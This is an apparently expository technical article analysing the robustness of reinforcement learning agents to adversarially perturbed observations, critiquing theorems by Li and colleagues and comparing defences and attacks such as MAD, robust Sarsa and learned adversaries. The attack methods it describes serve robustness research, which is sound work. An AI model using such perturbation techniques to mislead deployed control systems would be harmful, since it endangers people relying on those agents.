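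3. Compare any other policy under its own strongest attacker. Measured by Q*, none of its actions is worth more than the greedy one. Adding up the discounted shortfalls along its path, as in the performance difference lemma, shows that its attacked return is at most Q*.

Step 3 also follows more directly, because an attacked policy still only takes actions in the original MDP, where no policy can earn more than the optimal return.

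The operator is less useful for computing Q*. Repeating the ordinary Bellman update always leads to Q*, because each update shrinks the distance between any two estimates by at least a factor of γ. Li and colleagues show that their operator can increase that distance. They construct two estimates that are close everywhere but rank the actions differently at an observation within the attacker's reach, and one update can move them much further apart.

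For smooth environments, Li and colleagues prove that repeated updates bring the estimate to within

2γε/(1 − γ) · (L_r + γ · C · L_P)

of Q* in the limit. L_r and L_P measure how quickly the rewards and the transition probabilities change with the state, and C is a bound on the values. They describe the result as close to Q*, but it need not be. With γ = 0.99, ε = 1/255, rewards of at most 1, L_r = 0 and L_P = 1, the bound is 77, on a scale where no value of Q* exceeds 100.

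### What the assumption requires

The theorem is correct, so its relevance depends on how often its premises hold. Li and colleagues don't draw the consequences below, but each follows from their definitions.

Suppose the state space is connected, like an interval or a cube. Under the consistency assumption, every state has the same optimal actions as all states within ε of it. We can move from any state to any other in steps shorter than ε, and the optimal actions can't change at any step. So they are the same everywhere, and an agent can act optimally by always taking one fixed action, whatever it observes. Almost no task worth learning has an action that is optimal in every state. The line from the theorem on value errors doesn't have one either, which is why a term of 2ε remains there even when Q is exact.

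The assumption is more plausible when the state space consists of separate pieces. It holds if states with different best actions are always more than ε apart, and the best action can still differ between pieces.

The 2025 version forbids attacks that change which action is best. It doesn't change the environment, so it doesn't force a constant action. In the corridor, the attacker could no longer report cell 2 when the agent is in cell 1, and an agent with exact values would earn its full return. Zhang and colleagues illustrate the danger of false observations with a car that crashes into a wall because its GPS position is slightly off. The intrinsic formulation excludes this case if the false position calls for a different turn from the true one. But an attacker who interferes with GPS has no reason to respect that limit, and would need to know Q* to do so.

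So the argument depends on whether such cases are rare. Li and colleagues write that the difference between their formulation and the SA-MDP is "negligible in complex environments", and that theirs applies wherever the SA-MDP does.

### How large is the boundary tube?

They support this with a theorem that every state in the tube lies within ε of either a state where the best action is not unique or a point where Q* jumps in a way that changes the best action. They argue that in complex tasks ties are almost non-existent and such jumps are rare, so the measure of the tube is about O(ε^d), where d is the number of dimensions. This would be tiny for small ε and large d.

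The theorem is correct, but the estimate doesn't follow from it. Li and colleagues prove a bound of order ε^d only when Q* is continuous and the number of ties is finite. Each tie contributes one ε-ball, whose volume is proportional to ε^d. In two or more dimensions, this case is almost trivial. Removing a finite number of points from a square or a cube leaves it in one piece. The best action is unique on that piece and, by continuity, can't change without a tie, so one action is optimal everywhere.

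When different actions are best in different regions, the ties form the border between them. A tie between two actions is a single equation, Q*(s, a) = Q*(s, b), and the solutions of one equation in d unknowns typically form a surface of dimension d − 1. The states within ε of a surface make up a layer of thickness 2ε, so the measure of the tube is of order ε whatever the dimension. In a cube with sides of 1 and ε = 0.01, the two cases compare as follows:

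| Dimensions | Share of states near a single tie | Share near a flat border through the middle |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.02 | 0.02 |
| 2 | 0.0004 | 0.02 |
| 10 | 10⁻¹⁷ | 0.02 |

The estimates agree only in one dimension, where the border is a point.

A tilted border is worse, because an attacker who can change every coordinate can cross it more easily. If the best action for the images of 28,224 random pixels from the discussion of high-dimensional geometry depended on whether the total brightness was above or below its average, about 98% of those images would be in the tube at ε = 1/255. The tube's size is still of order ε, but multiplied by a factor that grows with the dimension.

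Many borders have the same effect. If the best action on an interval of length 1 alternated every 0.02, it would have only 49 ties, but an attacker with ε = 0.01 could reach one from every point between the first and the last. The borders have a total size of zero in all these examples. Li and colleagues also rely on the jumps of Q* having measure zero, but this doesn't protect against the attacker either, as the rational numbers showed. In physical tasks, jumps would often lie along surfaces too, such as the edge of a platform from which a robot can fall.

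The tube's size depends on the task, the attacker's budget and the shape of the borders. It may well be small in a particular task, as a 2% layer is, but it doesn't vanish just because the task is complex. Even a small tube may lead to a large loss of return if the agent has to pass through it often or at critical moments.

### Frames that no game produces

Li and colleagues' experimental evidence is stronger. Besides the DQN attacks that leave the optimal action unchanged, they report that agents trained with their method earn similar returns with and without attacks throughout training in four Atari games. In their conference slides, they describe the set of states that violate the assumption as "nearly empty".

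Equal returns with and without an attack would not be enough to show that altered observations rarely require a different action. In the three-state example, the coin-flip policy earns exactly 50 in both cases, although no optimal robust policy exists there. The Atari result is more persuasive because the returns are also high. If altered frames had often required a different action, no policy that uses only the current observation could have earned such high returns under attack.

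These attacks change each pixel by at most one brightness level. That is far too little to turn one real frame of Pong into another with the ball in a different place, so the assumption is unlikely to fail.

However, this defence of the assumption has little to do with the theorem about the tube. According to *Belief-Enriched Pessimistic Q-Learning against Adversarial State Perturbations* (Sun and Zheng, 2024), adding bounded noise to pixels mostly produces "invalid" states, frames that can't occur in the game under any policy. The game has no rewards or transitions for these frames, so it doesn't determine Q* there. Whether the assumption holds depends on the values we choose to give Q* at those frames.

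A natural choice is to give an altered frame the values of the real frame it came from. This works if any two real frames with different best actions are more than 2ε apart. No altered frame can then lie within ε of both, so the observation is always enough to identify a best action, and a policy that finds a nearby real frame and then acts on Q* does as well as it would without the attacker. The optimal policy can then be robust for the reason that Li and colleagues give, and the measure of the tube in the space of all possible images doesn't matter.

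The same reasoning helps to explain why an ordinary DQN fails in Pong. Training towards Q* constrains the network on real frames, but the attacker tests it on altered frames, which the Bellman equation doesn't cover. A policy can be optimal on real frames whatever it does on altered ones, so the designer has to choose those actions deliberately.

According to the slides, robustness "does not require sacrificing natural performance". That is true for well-separated frames, but not in the three-state example. There, the policy that stays with probability 0.9 earns at least 60.7 from every state under attack. Without an attack, it earns at most 65.9 from any state, while the optimal policy earns 100. With position sensors, joint angles or larger attack budgets, an observation can fit several real states, and a defence then has to handle that ambiguity.

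### Acting when several states are possible

Sun and Zheng have the agent ask which true states could lie behind the observation, and choose the action with the best worst case among them. For an observation s̃, their pessimistic policy is

π(s̃) = the action a that maximises min over s in B(s̃) of Q(s, a).

We can try this in the corridor, using the exact values of Q*:

| Reported cell | Possible true cells | Worst case, left | Worst case, right |
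|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1, 2 | 7.2 | 7.29 |
| 2 | 1, 2, 3 | 7.2 | 7.29 |
| 3 | 2, 3, 4 | 7.2 | 8.1 |
| 4 | 3, 4 | 7.29 | 9 |

Going right always has the better worst case, so the agent always goes right. Under attack it now earns 7.29 from cell 1 and 8.1 from cell 2, where the greedy policy earned 0. When it starts in cell 1 and nobody is attacking, it earns 0.71 less than the greedy policy. Only the rule for using the values has changed.

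In the three-state example, the rule doesn't determine which action to take, because both have a worst-case value of 99 under Q*. It also can't randomise between them, because it is deterministic.

An agent that plans for the worst state within ε of its observation can be far too cautious, because the true state is also within ε of the observation and the two can be up to 2ε apart. To narrow the range of states considered, Sun and Zheng have the agent keep a belief, a set of states consistent with its past observations and actions. After each action, the agent works out which states it could have reached from the old set and keeps those within ε of the new observation.

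For example, suppose the agent in the corridor sees a report of cell 2, so it could be in cell 1, 2 or 3. It moves right, so it must now be in cell 2, 3 or 4. If the next report is also cell 2, the agent can rule out cell 4, which is too far from the report, and cell 1, which it can't have reached. That leaves cells 2 and 3, whereas the report alone would leave three candidates. Zhang and colleagues had suggested using history, and this is one way to do it.

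With many continuous dimensions, the exact set is too hard to compute, so Sun and Zheng train a recurrent network to predict a few likely true states from past observations and actions. Unlike the exact set, these predictions may miss the true state. For games with pixel input, they add a diffusion model, a generative network that they train on valid frames to turn an altered frame back into a realistic one. The diffusion model doesn't require the value of ε.

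On a continuous 10 × 10 map with ε = 0.5, their method scored 176 under attack with the belief and −71 without it, according to results that Venkatesh and colleagues report from the earlier paper. When not under attack, the deployed agents scored 19.9 in Pong and 28.8 in Freeway, compared with 21 and 34 for an ordinary agent.

### Where the protection comes from

Sun and Zheng use the worst case over possible states both in the target of each Q update and when the agent chooses its actions. Searching for that worst case slows every decision. If pessimistic training alone made Q robust, the agent could skip the search after training and act greedily.

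To test this, Venkatesh and colleagues introduced pessimistic-behaviour, greedy-target Q-learning (PB-GT). During training, a PB-GT agent faces an attacker and acts by the worst-case rule, but it updates Q with the ordinary Bellman target. After training, it acts greedily. They then tested the values from both training methods with both the worst-case and greedy rules.

These are the average returns on the 5 × 5 grid with the gold and the bomb, again over 500 training runs:

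| Training of Q | Rule for acting | No attack | Attackers trained against that rule | Worst case |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | greedy | 7 | −612 | −969 |
| Pessimistic | worst-case | −687 | −435 | −744 |
| Pessimistic | greedy | −15 | −690 | −976 |
| PB-GT | greedy | 7 | −564 | −950 |
| PB-GT | worst-case | −732 | −611 | −848 |

The last column gives each run's lowest return across 21 learned attackers and the no-attack case. Switching from the greedy rule to the worst-case rule raised this return in 90% of runs with the pessimistic values and in 76% with the PB-GT values. Pessimistic training helped less, and only when combined with the worst-case rule. PB-GT with its own greedy rule was about as fragile as ordinary Q-learning.

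This is expected, given the boundary tube. Training with the ordinary Bellman target moves the agent's values towards Q*, even if the agent is attacked during training. On a grid this small, shifting the observed state by one cell often changes which action is best, so a greedy agent is vulnerable however accurate its values are.

The middle column isn't a fair comparison between the two rules, because only the attackers trained against the worst-case rule could see the agent's belief. Sun and Zheng had left it as an open problem to build an attacker that exploits the belief. The full pessimistic method returned −435 against attackers that could see the belief and −159 against attackers that couldn't.

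The full method's return in the table is −687 even when nobody attacks. With true observations, the agent still had on average between three and four cells that it couldn't rule out. Because the bomb might be in an adjacent cell, the agent often never approached the gold, and 70% of episodes reached the limit of 1,000 steps. In 268 of the 500 runs, the agent's caution did more damage than any attacker. The learned values did not cause the problem, since acting greedily on them typically led to the gold, with a median return of 7.

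The method looks much better with smaller perturbations. On a continuous version of the grid, with steps of 0.5 and ε = 0.25, Venkatesh and colleagues used a belief that always contains the true state, which requires knowing the exact dynamics. Over ten runs, the pessimistic agent earned 3.7 without an attack and 2.0 against an attacker that searched for the most harmful observation. An ordinary agent earned 4.1 without an attack and −20.8 under attack. A pessimistic agent without memory, which considered every state within ε of the observation, did worse than the ordinary agent under attack, earning −26.0. In a comparison of five runs, the PB-GT values worked at least as well as the pessimistic ones once the agent used the worst-case rule.

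In CartPole, where the agent balances a pole for up to 500 steps, the corresponding attack cut the ordinary agent's average from 500 to 300 steps and the pessimistic agent's from 500 to 459. PB-GT averaged only 134. There were only five runs, and in one the pessimistic agent did worse than the ordinary one.

Venkatesh and colleagues suggest a compromise for the small grid, in which the agent uses the worst-case rule only when many states remain possible or the best two actions are nearly tied, and acts greedily otherwise. They have not tested it. An attacker who knows when the agent switches could try to keep it using whichever of the two methods does more harm.

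## What training minimises: Bellman error and policy divergence

The guarantees so far depend on the distance between Q and Q*, which an agent can't measure because it doesn't have Q*. It can instead estimate the Bellman error, TQ − Q, where TQ is the right-hand side of the Bellman equation with Q in place of Q*. In practice, training stops at a small but nonzero Bellman error, and how close Q then is to Q* depends on how we measure both the Bellman error and the distance.

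### Stable and unstable equations

Li and colleagues call the Bellman equation stable from one norm to another if there is a constant C such that, whenever an estimate's Bellman error in the first norm is small enough, its value error in the second norm is at most C times that Bellman error. Without stability, the ratio of value error to Bellman error can be arbitrarily large.

They adapted the idea from research on physics-informed neural networks, which solve a differential equation by training a network to violate it as little as possible. *Is L² Physics-Informed Loss Always Suitable for Training Physics-Informed Neural Network?* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2022) studies the Hamilton–Jacobi–Bellman equation, the continuous-time counterpart of the Bellman equation. The usual loss is the average squared violation. For a class of these equations with n-dimensional states, Wang and colleagues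 proved stability, meaning that a small enough loss guarantees a function close to the solution, when the exponent in the loss is large enough. The exponent they need grows with n. They also found an equation for which every exponent up to n/4 fails, because a function can violate the equation by an arbitrarily small amount on average, satisfy the condition at the final time exactly, and still be arbitrarily far from the solution. The squared loss has exponent 2, so it can fail in eight or more dimensions. Their remedy was to minimise the largest violation by repeatedly searching for the points where the network violates the equation most and training on those.

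For the discounted Bellman equation, stability in the sup norm takes three steps to prove. Let D be the largest value error.

1. Since TQ* = Q*, we can write Q − Q* as (Q − TQ) + (TQ − TQ*).
2. The first part is at most the largest Bellman error.
3. If every value at the next state changes by at most D, their maximum also changes by at most D. After discounting, the second part is at most γD.

So D is at most the largest Bellman error plus γD, which gives

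‖Q − Q*‖∞ ≤ ‖TQ − Q‖∞ / (1 − γ).

The largest Bellman error must be taken over every state, including those in sets of measure zero, because a deterministic transition can lead to such a set. On the line from the value-error theorem, with k = 1 and γ = 0.9, if the largest Bellman error is 0.0001, Q is within 0.001 of Q*, so at most 1.1% of the line is vulnerable at ε = 0.01.

The bound is exact when Q is too high by the same amount c everywhere. TQ is then too high by γc, so most of the error cancels and the Bellman error is (1 − γ)c. This mistake is harmless because it doesn't change the order of the actions. In *Why Should I Trust You, Bellman?*, Fujimoto, Meger and colleagues (2022) identified such cancellation as a reason why the Bellman error is a poor measure of a value function's accuracy, even when we know the Bellman error for all states and actions. If γ = 0.99 and the largest Bellman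 error is 0.01, the largest value error can be anywhere from 0.005 to 1.

### A bump that the average misses

Ordinary training reduces an average Bellman error. Li and colleagues show that a small average error doesn't guarantee a small sup-norm value error. More generally, they show that the Bellman equation can be unstable from L_q to L_p whenever q is less than p, meaning that the value error can be large in L_p even when the Bellman error is small in L_q.

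The paper's example is another line from −1 to 1, with steps of 0.1. Going right gives a reward of k₂s and going left gives k₁s, where k₂ ≥ k₁ > 0, so going right is best to the right of zero. The paper adds a bump of height h to Q*'s value for going right, on a stretch of length w that begins at zero. The bump has sloping sides and is at full height on the middle half of the stretch.

This creates a Bellman error in three places:

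- On the bump itself, Q for going right has risen by up to h, but TQ has not changed.
- One step to the left, going right leads onto the bump, so TQ has risen by up to γh.
- One step to the right, going left leads onto the bump, with the same effect.

Each stretch has length w, so the L_q Bellman error is at most (1 + 2γ) · h · w^(1/q), which is less than 3h · w^(1/q). The L_p value error is at least h · (w/2)^(1/p), from the middle half alone. As w shrinks, the first quantity falls faster than the second if q < p, and their ratio grows without limit. For h = 1:

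| Length of the bump | L_1 Bellman error, at most | L_2 value error, at least | Sup-norm value error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.03 | 0.07 | 1 |
| 0.0001 | 0.0003 | 0.007 | 1 |
| 0.000001 | 0.000003 | 0.0007 | 1 |

The proof is correct, but this bump would not help an attacker. It raises the value of an action that is already the best, so the greedy policy stays the same in every state. To connect the Bellman error with vulnerability, we need errors that reverse the order of the actions.

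The estimate with 400 pits has such errors. It underestimates the best action by 3 in each pit. A step on that line is exactly two pit spacings long, so a move from one pit usually ends in another. The L_1 Bellman error is about 0.0012, almost the same as the L_1 value error, and the largest Bellman error is 3. An algorithm that stops when the average Bellman error reaches 0.0012 could therefore stop at an estimate that leaves every state except zero vulnerable.

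### When one average controls another

Li and colleagues also prove a positive result for finite exponents. Let C_{P,p} be the largest L_{p/(p−1)} norm that the probability density of the next state has, over all states and actions. It is large when a move can end only in a small region. The Bellman equation is stable from L_q to L_p if q ≥ p, γ · C_{P,p} < 1 and

γ · C_{P,p} · (|A| · m(S))^(1/p) < 1,

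where |A| is the number of actions and m(S) the measure of the state space. The proof follows the three steps above, with Hölder's inequality bounding the average over next states. For q = p, the constant is 1 divided by the amount by which the left-hand side falls short of 1. (The published condition on p also allows equality, which would mean dividing by zero.)

The condition is hard to meet. Suppose the state space is a line of length 2, there are two actions, and each move ends at a point drawn uniformly from an interval of length 0.02. Then C_{P,p} is 50^(1/p), and the condition requires p to be above 50 for γ = 0.9 and above 527 for γ = 0.99. If a move in d dimensions ends in a box a fiftieth as wide as the state space, the required p grows roughly in proportion to d, much like the exponent for the Hamilton–Jacobi–Bellman equation. DQN's loss corresponds to an exponent of 1, so the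 theorem usually doesn't apply to it.

Li and colleagues note that C_{P,p} approaches 1 as p grows, so γ · C_{P,p} < 1 once p is large enough. This is true if the next-state densities are bounded. But in their own example on a line, each action leads to a single point, so the next state has no density and the condition fails for every finite p.

An action-value function can then have a small average Bellman error but a large average value error. An example is the line where the agent should always move away from zero, with k = 1, steps of 0.01 and γ = 0.99. Let Q be the optimal action-value function of a task that differs only in paying an extra 10 for going right from a stretch of length 0.000001 at the right end of the line. In the true task, Q satisfies the Bellman equation exactly except on that stretch, where it is off by 10 for one action, so its L_1 Bellman error is 0.00001.

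But an agent at the right end stays there, so Q includes the extra 10 at every step from then on, which adds up to 1,000. The greedy policy therefore walks to the right end from anywhere, even from −1, which is 200 steps away. This is wrong on the whole left half of the line. Even without an attacker, the greedy policy's true return from −1 is about −14, while the optimal policy gets 100.

### States the agent never visits

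Because training averages the Bellman error over the agent's own transitions, frequently visited states count for more. Let d(s, a) be the density of the agent's discounted visits. Li and colleagues build it into the norm by multiplying the error by d before measuring it:

‖f‖_{p,d} = ‖d · f‖_p.

With p = 1, this is the average error over visits, which is roughly what DQN minimises. With p = ∞, it is the largest product of error and density, so a state with a thousandth of the usual density can have an error a thousand times as large and still give the same product.

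Weighting the Bellman error by visits reveals the mistake in the last example. If starting points are spread evenly over the line, an agent that always goes right spends about 43% of its discounted time at the right end, so the visit-weighted error is about 4.3 instead of 0.00001.

However, the agent can fail to detect any of the 400 pits. If it always starts at 0.8 and moves in steps of 0.01, it sees only multiples of 0.01, whatever actions it takes, and none of these states lies in a pit. It therefore measures a Bellman error of exactly zero, even though an attacker can mislead it in every state except zero. Fujimoto and colleagues found more generally that, with a finite amount of data, infinitely many suboptimal value functions can satisfy the Bellman equation exactly.

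Li and colleagues prove a version of this for agents that visit only separate points in the state space. Q can equal Q* at those points and at the states reached from them in one step, and differ from Q* by any constant everywhere else. Their example adds the same constant to every action's value, which leaves the greedy policy optimal, but the visits also don't constrain how Q ranks the actions elsewhere.

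To rule this out, their positive theorem for weighted norms requires the density of visits to be at least some c > 0 for every state and action. The unweighted Bellman error is then at most 1/c times the weighted one, so in the sup norm

‖Q − Q*‖∞ ≤ ‖TQ − Q‖_{∞,d} / (c · (1 − γ)).

If the state space is a line of length 2, there are two actions, and visits are spread evenly over both, then c is 1/4 and, for γ = 0.99, the factor multiplying the Bellman error is 400. If the visit density in one small region is a thousandth of that, the factor is 400,000.

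Li and colleagues argue that the condition holds in practice because agents explore. During training, a Q-learning agent usually takes a random action in a small fraction of steps, so they say it can visit any state–action pair with positive probability. Random actions ensure that the agent tries every action in the states it reaches, but not that it reaches every state, as the agent that starts at 0.8 shows. The density can be positive across a continuous state space only if the starting points or the transitions themselves are spread out.

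A density that is positive everywhere might still be useless if it is tiny in places. If an agent with two actions picks one at random in 1% of steps, it goes against its policy in 0.5% of steps, and the chance that it does so ten times in a row is about 10⁻²³. If it can reach a region only in that way, 1/c is extremely large.

The condition fails completely for altered images. Exploration changes the agent's buttons or motor commands, but the game still draws every frame, so an altered frame has zero density however much the agent explores. To constrain Q at an altered frame, a training method has to use the original frame's target, as Li and colleagues' surrogate losses do.

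### Policies given as probabilities

Policy-gradient methods use a network that outputs a probability π(a|s) for each action, and train it to increase the return. They don't choose actions by comparing estimates of Q*. REINFORCE is one of the oldest of these methods. Proximal policy optimisation (PPO), one of the most widely used, also limits how far a single update can move the policy.

Ghosh, Machado and Le Roux (2020), in *An operator view of policy gradient methods*, split such an update into two operations: constructing a better policy φ from the current one, and moving the network towards φ. For REINFORCE, if all values are positive, the better policy is

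φ(a|s) = π(a|s) · Q^π(s, a) / V^π(s),

where Q^π and V^π are returns under the current policy. For example, if two actions have a probability of 0.5 each and values of 3 and 1, φ gives them probabilities of 0.75 and 0.25.

The distance to φ in a state is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence,

KL(φ‖π) = Σ_a φ(a|s) · log( φ(a|s) / π(a|s) ),

which is zero only if the two policies agree there. Ghosh and colleagues prove that a REINFORCE update is one gradient step towards a smaller average of this divergence over states. The weight of a state is its density of visits times its value. If the policy is a table with separate probabilities for each state, the weights don't affect the final result, because the table can match φ in every state. A network that can't match φ everywhere has to compromise, and the weights then determine where it is least accurate.

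Li and colleagues describe PPO in the same way. Its target φ gives each action a probability proportional to exp(β · A), where the advantage A is how much better the action is than the policy's average and β is a positive constant. PPO swaps the two policies in the divergence and weights states by visits alone. To cover both methods, Li and colleagues define the k-measurement

D_k(φ‖π) = ( ∫ |μ(s) · KL(φ‖π)|^k ds )^(1/k),

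where μ(s) is the weight of state s. REINFORCE and PPO both minimise it for k = 1. With k = ∞, it is the largest weighted divergence in any state.

### Small average divergence, universal vulnerability

Li and colleagues then compare the two sets for policies. S_sub and S_adv are defined as before, except that the agent takes the action with the highest probability. They prove in Theorem 20 that there is an MDP in which, for any ε > 0, δ > 0 and finite k, a policy π can be within δ of a target φ by the k-measurement and wrong on a set of states of measure O(δ), while every state is vulnerable. The theorem requires φ to rank the actions correctly in every state.

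The construction puts narrow notches in the policy instead of pits in Q. Suppose the states are uniformly distributed between −½ and ½, and the best action changes at zero. The target gives the best action a probability of 0.99 and the other action 0.01. The policy matches the target except in 50 notches, each 0.000001 long and centred at ±0.01, ±0.03 and so on to ±0.49, where it swaps the two probabilities. The divergence in a notch is 0.98 · log 99, or about 4.5, but the average over all states is only about 0.0002. From every state, an attacker with ε = 0.01 can reach a notch on the same side of zero.

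This works only if the probabilities stay away from zero. If π gave the best action zero probability in a notch, KL(φ‖π) would be infinite there, and even a very short notch would make the average infinite. Li and colleagues therefore first clip the target's probabilities so that none is below a small threshold.

The training target may not rank the actions correctly, although the theorem assumes it does. Suppose a bad action is worth 1 and a good one is worth 2, and the current policy chooses them with probabilities 0.9 and 0.1. In REINFORCE, the improved policy used as the target has probabilities 0.82 and 0.18. It still ranks the bad action first, so a network that matched it perfectly would choose wrongly. The definitions also assume a finite number of actions, but Li and colleagues test their version of PPO on simulated robots with continuous actions.

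### What a small largest divergence guarantees

Theorem 21 is the counterpart for k = ∞. Suppose that the weighted divergence between φ and π is at most δ in every state. By Pinsker's inequality, the changes in the action probabilities in state s then add up to at most √(2δ/μ(s)). So π can't reverse two actions if their probabilities under φ differ by more than twice that. Let S_δ be the set of states where some pair of actions is closer than this, and h(δ) its measure. The theorem states that, for any MDP,

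m(S_sub) = O(h(δ)) and m(S_adv) = 2ε + O(h(δ)),

provided that S_δ consists of finitely many connected pieces.

This works well in a favourable case. On the interval from −½ to ½ with μ = 1, suppose the target chooses the right-hand action with probability ½ + s. The probabilities of the two actions then differ by 2|s|, and S_δ extends √(2δ) to each side of zero. For δ = 0.0001, h(δ) is about 0.028, and with ε = 0.01 at most 4.8% of the states are vulnerable. To halve h(δ), training has to reduce the largest divergence to a quarter of its value.

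The weights weaken the guarantee in rarely visited states. Two probabilities can't differ by more than 1, so any state with μ(s) ≤ 8δ belongs to S_δ automatically. The theorem requires μ to be positive everywhere, so it again doesn't cover altered images that never occur in play.

The definition of S_δ also needs a correction, because it compares every pair of actions. If there are three actions and the target always takes the best one, the other two are tied at probability zero, so every state belongs to S_δ even when δ = 0. This contradicts Li and colleagues' statement that h(0) = 0. Comparing only the best action with each of the others fixes the problem, if we also assume that the target has ties only on a set of measure zero.

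Even with this correction, the value 2ε doesn't hold for every MDP. If π matches a target that always takes the best action, the vulnerable states are exactly the boundary tube. The tube's measure is 0 if one action is best everywhere, and 10ε if the best action changes at five well-separated points on a line. In two or more dimensions, it depends on the size and shape of the boundaries. The value 2ε is right for a line with a single change in the best action, as in the value-error theorem. Li and colleagues' proof ends with h(δ) + O(ε), where the constant in O(ε) depends on the number of pieces and their shape.

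A single switch isn't enough either. In a variant of the 50-notch example, the target gives the best action a probability of 0.51 in the notches and 0.99 elsewhere. The policy matches the target except in the notches, where it gives that action a probability of 0.49. The largest divergence is then about 0.0008. With δ = 0.001, S_δ consists of the notches and h(δ) is 0.00005, so the theorem would predict a vulnerable set of measure about 0.02, but every state is vulnerable. As the notches get narrower, h(δ) approaches zero and every state remains vulnerable, so no choice of constant makes the formula correct.

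A correct version has to count the places where the target is nearly undecided. Every vulnerable state lies either in the boundary tube or within ε of S_δ. On a line where the best action switches b times and S_δ consists of n intervals,

m(S_adv) ≤ h(δ) + 2ε(n + b).

The value-error theorem avoids this problem because the action gap of Q* on its line grows with distance from zero, so near-ties can occur only near zero. The policy theorem places no comparable restriction on φ. PPO's target has near-ties wherever the difference between two advantages is small relative to 1/β, so the number of intervals depends on the task, the current policy and β.

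## From vulnerable states to lost return

How much return an attacker can take depends on how many states are vulnerable, how often the agent reaches them, and how much return it loses by taking the wrong actions there.

Suppose every state has two actions, and one is always better by 0.0001. If the attacker can choose the agent's action everywhere, every state is vulnerable, but with γ = 0.99 the total loss is at most 0.0001/(1 − γ) = 0.01. Now suppose a walking robot earns 1 for every step it stays upright, for a return of 100 with the same γ. After ten steps it must pass through the only vulnerable state, where a wrong action makes it fall. The attacker can reduce its return to 9.6.

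### The states an attacked agent visits

An attacked policy is itself a policy, because the agent's policy π and the adversary ν together form a single rule for acting in the true state. The performance difference lemma therefore applies to it. Let c_ν(s) be the highest Q* value in s minus the Q* value of the action the agent takes under attack. Then

V*(s₀) − V^(π∘ν)(s₀) = E[ c_ν(s) ] / (1 − γ),

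where π∘ν is the attacked policy and the average is over its discounted visits. For a greedy policy, c_ν is zero outside the vulnerable set.

We can check this on the line with 400 pits, where γ = 0.9. Under attack, the agent walks from 0.8 towards zero, and its discounted average position is 0.71. A wrong step there loses about 1.59. Dividing by 1 − γ = 0.1 gives 15.9, which matches the loss found earlier.

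Without an attack, the same agent walks away from zero. The two paths share only their starting point, so data from natural runs would not include the states where the attacked agent loses its return. Similarly, a robot that an attacker has tipped off balance may be leaning at angles it never experienced in training, where its policy fails even with true observations and the attacker no longer needs to interfere.

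If we replace Q* with Q^π, the values under π, the lemma also gives the drop from the policy's own natural return. Some of the losses can then be negative, because a changed action may be better than π's original choice. In tests by Zhang and colleagues, an ordinary policy for a simulated humanoid earned a reward of 5,271 without an attack and 5,648 under random perturbations. Chance may explain part of the increase, since the natural rewards had a standard deviation of 1,074 over 50 episodes.

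### A bound from changes in the action probabilities

Zhang and colleagues bound the loss without knowing which states the attacked agent visits. Let τ be the largest change in action probabilities that the attacker can cause in any state. They measure it by total variation distance, the amount of probability that moves from some actions to others. Let R be the largest absolute reward. Their theorem states that, even for the strongest adversary,

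V^π(s) − V^(π∘ν)(s) ≤ 2 · (1 + γ/(1 − γ)²) · R · τ

from every state s. For γ = 0.99, the constant is 2 × (1 + 9,900) = 19,802.

If rewards lie between −1 and 1, returns lie between −100 and 100, so no attack can reduce the return by more than 200. The bound reaches that level when the attacker can shift about 1% of the policy's action probability. For a robot policy that adds Gaussian noise to a motor command, this happens when the attack shifts the average command by only 2.5% of the noise's standard deviation. For a greedy policy, τ is either 0 or 1. If the attacker can change the action in even one state, the bound is 19,802, or 99 times the largest possible loss. The bound is the same even if the agent never visits that state or the new action is no worse.

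The constant has to be this large because the theorem covers every MDP. For example, an agent might earn 1 per step until it falls and −1 per step from the fall onwards. Without an attack, it never falls. If an attacker can give it a 0.1% chance of falling at each step, the agent's return drops by 18.2, close to the bound of 19.8.

With a chance of 0.001%, the loss is 0.1998 and the bound is 0.1980, so the published constant is slightly too small. The proof leaves out a factor of 1/(1 − γ) in one term. Restoring it raises the constant to 2R/(1 − γ)², which is 20,000 here.

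In most tasks the bound is loose because most mistakes aren't fatal. Let G be the largest difference in Q^π between two actions in the same state. By the lemma, the loss is at most

τ · G / (1 − γ).

If no single mistake lowers the return by more than 1, moving 1% of the probability lowers it by at most 1 in total, compared with 198 under the original bound. This version requires knowing how much mistakes lower the return, which can't be determined from the action probabilities alone.

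A small loss also doesn't imply a good return under attack. For the coin-flip policy in the three-state example, τ is zero, but the policy earns only 50 out of a possible 100.

### One-step attacks and learned adversaries

Researchers measure the loss in practice by running attacks, many of which choose each perturbation separately. The maximal action difference (MAD) attack, which Zhang and colleagues introduced, searches for the observation that most changes the policy's action probabilities, whether or not the new action is harmful.

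Other one-step attacks use a critic, which estimates the value of actions, to find the observation that leads to the lowest-valued action. Their success depends on the critic's quality. PPO learns the values of states, not actions, so some attackers show the agent the observation with the lowest state value. But an observation with a low value need not lead to a bad action. On Walker2d, a simulated two-legged robot, the state-value attack reduced an ordinary PPO policy's reward only from 4,620 to 4,589. Zhang and colleagues instead learned action values for the finished policy from its own runs, with a penalty that keeps the estimates steady when the action changes slightly. Their attack, robust Sarsa, reduced the same policy's reward to 914.

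An attacker that looks only one step ahead can choose badly even with exact action values, because these values assume that nobody interferes after the current step. Suppose a delivery robot reaches a junction where the action values, ignoring discounting, are 10 for the main road, 9 for a side street and 5 for turning back. The attacker can induce any of these choices. It cannot interfere on the main road, but on the side street it can make the robot drive into a canal, for a return of 0. A one-step attacker makes the robot turn back, for a return of 5. An attacker that plans ahead makes it take the side street, although this lowers the action value by only 1, and then makes it drive into the canal.

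In terms of the lemma, a one-step attacker tries to make c_ν(s) large in the current state, without considering which states come next. The strongest adversary takes both into account. For a fixed policy and a small known MDP, we can compute its effect exactly by repeating the update

V(s) ← min over s′ in B(s) of Σ_a π(a|s′) · ( r(s, a) + γ · E[V(next state)] ).

Zhang and colleagues prove that each round multiplies the error by at most γ, and that the strongest adversary never needs to randomise. In larger tasks, attackers approximate this adversary by training a second agent.

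Li and colleagues compared several attacks on ordinary PPO policies:

| Task | No attack | MAD | Robust Sarsa | Learned adversary (SA-RL) | Learned adversary (PA-AD) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper | 3,081 | 1,763 | 756 | 79 | 823 |
| Walker2d | 4,622 | 4,507 | 1,062 | 719 | 336 |
| HalfCheetah | 5,048 | 918 | 1,049 | −213 | −69 |
| Ant | 5,381 | 1,768 | 1,097 | −1,398 | −3,107 |

SA-RL learns to choose the perturbation directly. PA-AD learns which way to push the policy's action, then uses the network's gradient to find an observation that pushes it that way.

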